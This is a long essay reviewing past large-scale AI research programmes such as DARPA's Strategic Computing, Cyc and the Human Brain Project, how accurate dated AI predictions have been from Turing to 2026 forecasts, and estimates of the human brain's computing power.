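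Opinions of the result differed. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism and the use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software. The *New York Times* report that Watkins reproduces, published the day after Bibel's evaluation, said that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry didn't want the technology. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Both accounts can be true, since engineers can build a very fast machine that few people have a use for.

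Nakamura and Shibuya (*Japan's technology policy*, 1996) reply that the government never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, and was paying for basic research to benefit the world. If so, giving away the software did not mean admitting defeat. The project also trained hundreds of engineers in advanced computer science. But this defence concerns commercial success, and the project also had technical goals. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the project, said that critics were attacking it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

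The engineers knew how to divide a parallel computer into processors, connections between them, an operating system and a language, which different teams could work on. Nobody had a similar list of parts for a machine that understands what people want. The engineers could also count inferences per second, but they had no evidence of how many understanding would take, or whether it consisted of logical inference at all.

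### A billion dollars from the Pentagon

The Fifth Generation alarmed the US Congress, which helped DARPA get money for its own programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of that programme, puts total spending from 1983 to 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68. DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew the funding, so the two historians had unusual access to the agency's records without having to write what it wanted.

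Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster parallel computers possible, and AI software running on those computers would make new military systems possible. DARPA chose three such systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders plan battles. All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. DARPA hoped for a general-purpose version that users could load with knowledge of any subject.

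The 1983 plan looked like engineering because it set numerical targets. The vehicle would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The planners thought this would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 per second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The plan called for later systems to have 30,000 rules.

These figures specified how fast a computer should apply its rules, but not where the rules would come from. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the early 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. More seriously, no one had shown that a vehicle with 6,500 rules could drive, because no one had built a vehicle with 3,000 rules that could drive half as well.

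Kahn may have sensed that he could schedule the hardware but not the AI software. In a draft from May 1983, he gave dates for hardware goals, such as raising signal processing from at most 50 million operations per second to a trillion by 1990. For the AI software, he gave numerical targets but no dates. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted a plan he could sell to Congress, and the version published that October had timelines for everything. To set them, Kahn asked specialists where their fields might be in five or ten years if they had enough money.

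DARPA paid two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose expert system. Both produced useful pieces, including better ways to reason with uncertain information, but neither could combine them into a tool that worked across subjects. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, had already argued that expert systems owed their success to clever programming for narrow tasks, not to any general principle of intelligence. He told both companies not to expect further support after their contracts ended.

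The self-driving vehicle made more visible progress. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, about walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, and by November it was averaging 14 kilometres per hour and could steer round plastic bins in the road. But its vision system confused the road with dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto it, and when the autumn sun was low, glare from polished pebbles in the surface dazzled the camera. The engineers' first usable method of finding the road assumed that the ground was flat. They wrote another for hills, which failed on curves, and a third for curves, which ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

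### Why speech recognition succeeded

Other parts of the same programme went well. DARPA wanted a system that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and Roland and Shiman report that the researchers met or exceeded their targets. They did so with statistics. If $A$ is the recorded sound and $W$ is a possible sequence of words, the program looks for the sequence

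$$\hat W = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would make that sound. Researchers reduced spoken English to 48 basic sounds and silence, and estimated this probability from recordings. The second factor is the probability that anyone would say those words, which they estimated by counting how often particular words follow others. "Turn right" and "turn write" sound the same, so only the second factor can separate them. It is lower for "turn write" because hardly anyone says that.

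Speech recognition therefore had both signs. Teams could work on its two sub-problems separately, and each estimate improved with more examples. Researchers could also measure progress by counting the words a program got wrong. Vision and expert-system researchers had nothing comparable for their hardest goals.

This contrast also helps show how far bad management was to blame. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, and conclude that it "failed for want of connection" between its parts. The management was certainly poor. DARPA signed some vision research contracts only after the first demonstration of the vehicle that was supposed to use the results. But the speech researchers worked for the same office and went through the same budget cuts and changes of director. Better managers might have produced a better vehicle, but they could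 not have solved the technical problem of making a computer see.

The essayist Gwern, reviewing the history in *ARPA and SCI*, puts most of the blame on the technology. The faster chips and parallel computers arrived, but the expert systems could not use them. Neural networks later could, but they needed computers and datasets thousands of times larger than any that existed at the time.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the computers DARPA hoped for in the 1980s would have been too slow to train later neural networks. DARPA wanted expert systems running by 1992 on a gigaflop computer, which does $10^9$ operations per second. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over much of the field in 2012, took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations to train, or about 16 years on such a machine. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which would have taken the same machine about ten million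 years. A few hundred of these machines might have made training AlexNet feasible, at enormous expense, but no budget could have bought enough of them to train GPT-3.

Some of DARPA's choices were also at fault, not just weak computers. Carnegie Mellon University had built its own experimental vehicles under the programme, and continued after DARPA cancelled the official one. Its second vehicle, built in the early 1990s, used neural networks and reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. Roland and Shiman note that the programme had "discounted" neural networks. A better method for the narrow task of following a highway could therefore already run on the computers of the day, but DARPA had mostly funded other methods.

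The billion dollars also bought things that people used. DARPA ran a service that made experimental chips for university researchers within about two months, and helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work. A logistics program called DART helped the US military plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts it justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Gwern traces today's self-driving taxis to the failed vehicle through races DARPA organised in the 2000s. These are good arguments for funding research, but they don't show that a sponsor can order a particular result by a particular year. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that while DARPA was spending heavily on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money.

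### Thirty million pieces of common sense

American companies responded to the Fifth Generation by forming a joint research company in Texas called MCC. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project there named Cyc, which he led until his death in 2023.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, set out to solve two problems with expert systems. The programs failed in situations their builders had not foreseen, and entering knowledge by hand took too much labour. Lenat had run into a similar limit with his earlier programs, which made small discoveries in mathematics. According to an essay by Yuxi Liu, copied on the website Neon Vagabond, they began well but would soon "run out of steam". Lenat decided that they lacked common sense, the huge stock of ordinary facts that people seldom bother to write down.

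Lenat's remedy was to have staff write those facts in a logical language until Cyc knew enough to read ordinary text. It would then learn by itself, which would solve the labour problem. In 1986 he estimated that the hand-written part would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. According to Liu's figures, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it eventually took about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat repeatedly predicted that the breakthrough was close, but Cyc never started learning by itself as he had planned.

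Liu's figures work out at about 15,000 assertions per person-year, or less than $7 each. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1994, could therefore have given a sponsor a good estimate of what another million assertions would cost, but not of how much they would improve Cyc's ability to read. Estimating the improvement would have required a record of how well Cyc read with one million assertions, then two, then four. Without that record, Cycorp could not tell whether 30 million assertions were nearly enough or far too few, or whether any number would be enough.

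Cyc did find some paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that looked for insider dealing. It flagged one possible case after an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years before, from which it inferred that they must know each other. Marcus, who is sympathetic to the approach, credits Lenat in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* with being the first to try really hard to make it work. Lenat's supporters can also say that he never had much money, since 2,000 person-years over forty years is an average of 50 people. But a sponsor who considered giving him 5,000 people would have wanted some evidence that adding assertions made Cyc better at reading.

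### A brain in a decade

The Human Brain Project, which started in 2013, took a different approach. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within ten years. Such a simulation might think, though the project's main aims were to understand the brain and treat its diseases. The formal goal was much vaguer. The 2012 wording, repeated in the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, was to lay "technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research. It didn't mention a complete simulation or a deadline.

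The project did rather well against its formal goal. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024) reports that independent scientists who assessed the project for the European Commission found that it had made significant contributions and had a lasting effect on the field. Jülich, a German research centre, was a leading member of the project. The researchers produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and a set of shared online tools called EBRAINS. They also built computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery in a trial with 356 patients.

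It fell far short of Markram's goal. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, with about 5 million neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, more than 17,000 times as many. Markram's older Swiss programme, Blue Brain, began in 2005 and had a smaller target. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* gives the programme's aim for 2024 as a model of a whole mouse brain.

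The project had problems with both money and management. It received €607 million of the €1 billion it had been promised. In 2014 Markram and two colleagues on the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board replaced the committee the following year. But even if the missing €393 million had produced results at the same rate as the rest, the project would have achieved less than twice as much, which is very little against a gap of that size.

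The neuroscientist David Hansel, who did not take part, told the magazine that the project had no list of the most important questions it could reasonably answer, and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain". His criticism closely fits the first sign. The researchers could estimate how much computing a larger model would need, but they had no measurements of how a model's size related to how well it reproduced what a brain does.

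Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Roland and Shiman make a similar point about DARPA, which had to promise a lot to get a billion dollars from Congress. When sponsors choose proposals partly for how much they promise, the winners will tend to be those that promised too much. Some of these failures may therefore be better evidence of how people win grants than of what researchers privately expected.

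### How far the four cases apply today

All four efforts failed, but they are weaker evidence against a new programme than four independent failures would be. Three of them began between 1982 and 1984, two in reaction to the first, and all three relied on people writing knowledge down as symbols and rules. If that method could not work, all three would have failed. These three are perhaps better evidence against hand-written rules than against large AI programmes.

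None of the four was a sprint project either. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.002% of American GDP at the time. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 200 times that share. Allowing for inflation, all four programmes together cost less than a fifth as much as the Manhattan Project. So we can't infer from them what a programme of that size would achieve once the main ideas are in place. Levin and Maas add that if governments try ten sprints and the first nine fail because they are premature, the tenth can still work.

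The cases show that a detailed plan is weak evidence that a problem is ready for one. DARPA's plan had milestones, budgets and targets for rules per second, and able people believed in it. In each programme, the builders spent the money on more of something they could count, whether inferences, rules, assertions or neurons, and assumed that the ability they wanted would follow. In 1983, a sponsor could have checked that assumption by asking for a graph of driving mistakes against the number of rules. Nobody could have drawn it, but a few years later the speech researchers could plot their error rates against the amount of recorded speech they used.

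## How accurate have dated predictions been?

Researchers have been predicting dates for thinking machines since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed for us to check them. The famous early predictions were much too optimistic. Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### What the pioneers predicted

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer storing $10^9$ binary digits could hold a written conversation so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about that much memory (125 megabytes), but no program could do what Turing described. Language models could by 2025, when questioners in a San Diego study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, and GPT-4.5 needs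 thousands of times as much storage as he predicted. He also didn't equate this test with human-level AI. In a BBC discussion in 1952 he said that a machine would need at least 100 years to have any chance of passing with no questions barred.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made bolder predictions in a 1957 talk. He said that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", without giving a date. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics found beautiful. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. The music prediction is harder to judge, because Simon didn't say which critics had to agree.

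Simon's most quoted line is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, since Simon says in the same passage that people would keep jobs that need flexibility in rough surroundings and some kinds of problem-solving. But Simon thought people would keep those jobs because machines had less of an economic advantage there, while "technologically" machines could do everything. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, even though he wasn't predicting HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human workers at every task.

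The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected this machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had chosen in 1962.

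Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant by the mid-1990s, and he was wrong. A more extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article, by Brad Darrach, had other errors. It misspelled the name of the robot it described, called Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot might explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared John McCarthy's view at the time and expected the work to take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest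 evidence of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981.

### How typical the optimism was

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some, but not all, of the first researchers expected to build it within a couple of decades. The vast majority of early papers gave no date. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about their expectations, so the surviving predictions could make the field look more optimistic than it was.

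Some prominent researchers were doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704. Minsky also offered to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

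The best evidence of typical expert opinion at the time is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nearly three-quarters were therefore less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. But the 59% who expected it within 50 years were still too early, since hardly anyone in 2022 thought machines had reached human level.

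McCarthy seems to have become much more cautious. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy later gave a range of five to five hundred years. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article that quotes this range and an earlier version of the remark about Einsteins, in which McCarthy wanted the Einsteins to come before the Manhattan Project.

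*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, with a 1965 attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The Dartmouth organisers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, had built or programmed machines and split the problem into sensible parts. They expected ten people to make a significant advance on at least one of those parts in one summer. Dreyfus had no background in computing and compared the field to alchemy. He said that early successes would keep leading to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. Dreyfus was largely right, but this would have been hard to foresee because the Dartmouth group seemed more reliable by every usual sign.

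### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

A few famous quotations can't show how well people predict in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers had compiled it for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by searching the literature since 1950. Each entry also recorded the basis for the prediction, such as a causal model, an extended trend, a philosophical argument or an expert's authority.

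Armstrong then reduced every prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year by which someone gave AI a 50% chance. He left dates for partial or superintelligent AI unchanged. The results were scattered, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. The one clear pattern was a preference for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. There was no sign that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, a popular theory at the time. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

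Because of a mistake, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, a claim many people have repeated. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority", which described how someone had reached a date, not whether they were an expert. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that he had coded the data this way and that a misunderstanding had followed.

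Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Grace reports that 54% of researchers working specifically on general intelligence predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These figures don't show which group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so optimism may lead to expertise as well as result from it.

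The collection also contained duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and some predictions that weren't about general AI. AI Impacts removed these to produce a cleaned version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which has 65 predictions. AI Impacts also found that public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, presumably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three small groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

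The preference for "about 20 years away" survived the corrections, at least among AI researchers and futurists, and people often treat it as proof that forecasters are guessing. It need not be. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, $p$, however long people have already waited. The median wait is then

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and with $p = 3.4\%$ it is 20 years. Someone who believed this could honestly say "20 years" in 1952, 1972, 1992 and 2012. But the chance of waiting those sixty years without success would be only about 12.5%, so by 2012 they ought to have suspected that $p$ was lower.

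Armstrong and Sotala also explain why we should expect experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. People develop good judgment when they repeatedly make similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice with human-level AI. They also separate "grind" from "insight", much the same distinction as between engineering and discovery. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote. People who base their predictions on faster computers treat human-level AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala object that few of them give any reason to think no new ideas are needed.

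### When forecasters began to expect too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

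One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Over the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four results. The questions weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, so it is fairer to count the four misses as one large mistake about language models. The forecasters weren't too pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

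*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is the most thorough recent comparison. Todd checked his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. Several of the forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The 80% task time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The panel's figures for it come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the latest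 revenue total comes from Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% task time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
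| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| First AI solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, which were therefore further off. The panel gave its forecasts for METR's measure in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The latest published figure was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR published the result of just over three hours.

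The biggest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take about 30 years to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in less than two. Other groups were closer but still predicted too late a date. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, although their question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

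Todd gives two main reasons for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also expected test scores to rise by a fixed number of points each period, when low scores on a new test often keep doubling until they get near the top. A score that has risen from 2% to 4% would go on to 6%, 8% and 10% if it kept gaining two points, but to 8%, 16% and 32% if it kept doubling.

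Some forecasters have not underestimated how fast AI would improve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On one test of software repair they predicted 88%, which was higher than the actual 80.9%. But even this group underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

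*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted faster progress than almost any of these forecasts. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027. The group has since compared the scenario's early milestones with events and found, as Todd reports, that progress has run at 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 12 months after its start would happen after 16 months. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The group was assessing its own forecast, and the figure for overall pace depends on which measures are included. Even so, this is a good result for such a specific scenario, especially since the group meant it as the single most likely course of events and thought there was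 about an even chance that the events would happen later. But the comparison covers only the period that has already passed, and the most disputed events come later in the scenario.

### The claims that failed

Over the same period, some of the best-known people in AI made short-range predictions that didn't come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks high-profile public predictions, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than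 radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by about 17% between 2014 and 2023.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. At the upper end, that is three times as long as they predicted. If leaders are wrong by the same proportion over longer periods, something they expect in five years could take 15. Todd's evidence doesn't show whether the error grows in this way or stays at about a year.

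The same companies seem to have been too cautious in predicting their revenue. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion by 2027. By August 2026, their combined annualized revenue had already passed that figure. Their leaders may know less about customers than about models, but a company also has reasons to promise the public impressive technology and to give investors modest revenue forecasts, since investors will hold it to them.

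### How the choice of predictions changes the score

Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated AI, while AI Forecast Ledger gives its forecasters one success out of five. Both can be right because they assessed different predictions. Todd's are mostly numerical forecasts of test scores and revenue. AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent claims, and people are more likely to repeat a claim if it is extreme.

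A prediction's score also depends on the rules for marking it. The website judges Hinton's prediction by how many radiologists have jobs, but Hinton's claim was about how well software would read scans, and a hospital can buy good software and still need more staff. Altman hedged his prediction, writing only that "we may see" agents join the workforce. The one prediction the website counts as a success is the Olympiad gold medal, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky had disagreed with Paul Christiano about the chance of a gold medal, and his estimate of "at least 16%" was closer than Christiano's 8%, but he hadn't said that it would happen.

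A fairer method uses the probabilities. In the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event a chance $p$ gets a penalty of $(p-1)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. On the Olympiad, a forecast of 16% gets a penalty of 0.71 and 8% gets 0.85, while 50% would have gotten 0.25. Forecasters can also state in advance what a good result would look like. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) tracks ten predictions, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. If those probabilities are well judged, about four of the likelier predictions and one of the less likely ones should come true. The forecasts would therefore look worse if all ten came true, even though that would be a perfect score by a simple count.

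*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AGI by 2027 was plausible. It rates three as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to judge. It notes that concrete numerical claims are the easiest to score, so they count for more in the total than strategic claims that may be more important.

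Timing creates a further bias. When Todd wrote in October 2026, year-end forecasts that were too low had already failed, but those that looked too high, including Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue, still had two months to come true. The bias is reversed for human-level AI. Until it arrives, only predictions that were too early can fail, so all 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were bound to be too optimistic. For example, a 1960 prediction that it would take a thousand years could be proved wrong only by somebody building it sooner.

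### Why good short-range forecasts don't give the date

Forecasters' accuracy over the last 18 months gives little reason to prefer one date for human-level AI over another. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey, forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

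Two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. That is largely how Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, differs from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to what AI can do in real work than Lifland does. Neither an accurate forecast of FrontierMath scores nor 18 months of results can settle that disagreement. The results all come from one method during one period of rapid investment, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have done well without knowing where it stops.

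The underestimates still give some reason to trust researchers' dates for human-level AI less, since researchers whose forecast for mathematics was 28 years too late may also expect other abilities too late. But not all recent forecasts underestimated AI. Most forecasters expected it to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

Simon's chess prediction is a useful comparison because many of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. If they had been right, a computer would have become chess champion at about the time human-level AI arrived. But a researcher in 1957 who knew that the champion would lose to a computer in 1997, and so predicted human-level AI for about that year, would have been more than 25 years too early, even by the generous standard of Chen and colleagues.

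## Can a date be worked out from the human brain?

Predicting the date of human-level AI from a trend in computing power requires an estimate of how much would be enough. The human brain is the obvious benchmark because it already does human-level thinking. Since the 1970s, researchers have estimated how many operations the brain does per second and predicted when computers would match it. A more direct approach is to copy a brain into a computer, cell by cell.

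### Counting the brain's operations

Hans Moravec made one of the first estimates of the brain's computing power around 1974. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that comparing the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits gave roughly $10^{12}$ operations per second, when AI researchers' computers ran at about a million. Intel had just put a computer on a single chip, and Moravec thought an Apollo-scale effort might connect a million such chips. By 1988, in the book *Mind Children*, Moravec had raised the estimate to $10^{13}$.

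In 1998 Moravec worked from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, arrived at $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

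Ray Kurzweil got a higher figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. That comes to $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, which he expected an ordinary personal computer to reach by about 2020. He expected human-level AI later, by 2029.

Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 video game graphics card that does about $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, although this is well short of Kurzweil's figure. But nobody had the software to make the card think like a person. Both forecasters knew software was a separate problem. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots with computers of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, decades after the hardware would be cheap.

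Carlsmith (2020) made a more careful estimate in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. The method Carlsmith relies on most counts spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ spikes cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to calculate the effect of each spike gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith's best guess is that this range also covers learning and that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, wouldn't add much.

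Another method, which Moravec used, estimates the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Besides finding edges and movement, the retina does things like adapt to changing light. Scaling these networks up gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ operations per second for the whole brain. Image-recognition networks suggest a lower figure. One can label ten photographs a second using only $10^{10}$ operations per second, though the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1–10% of the brain's neurons, does much more than label photographs.

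Physics also sets a limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures per second. The fourth method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, uses how much information brain cells send each other.

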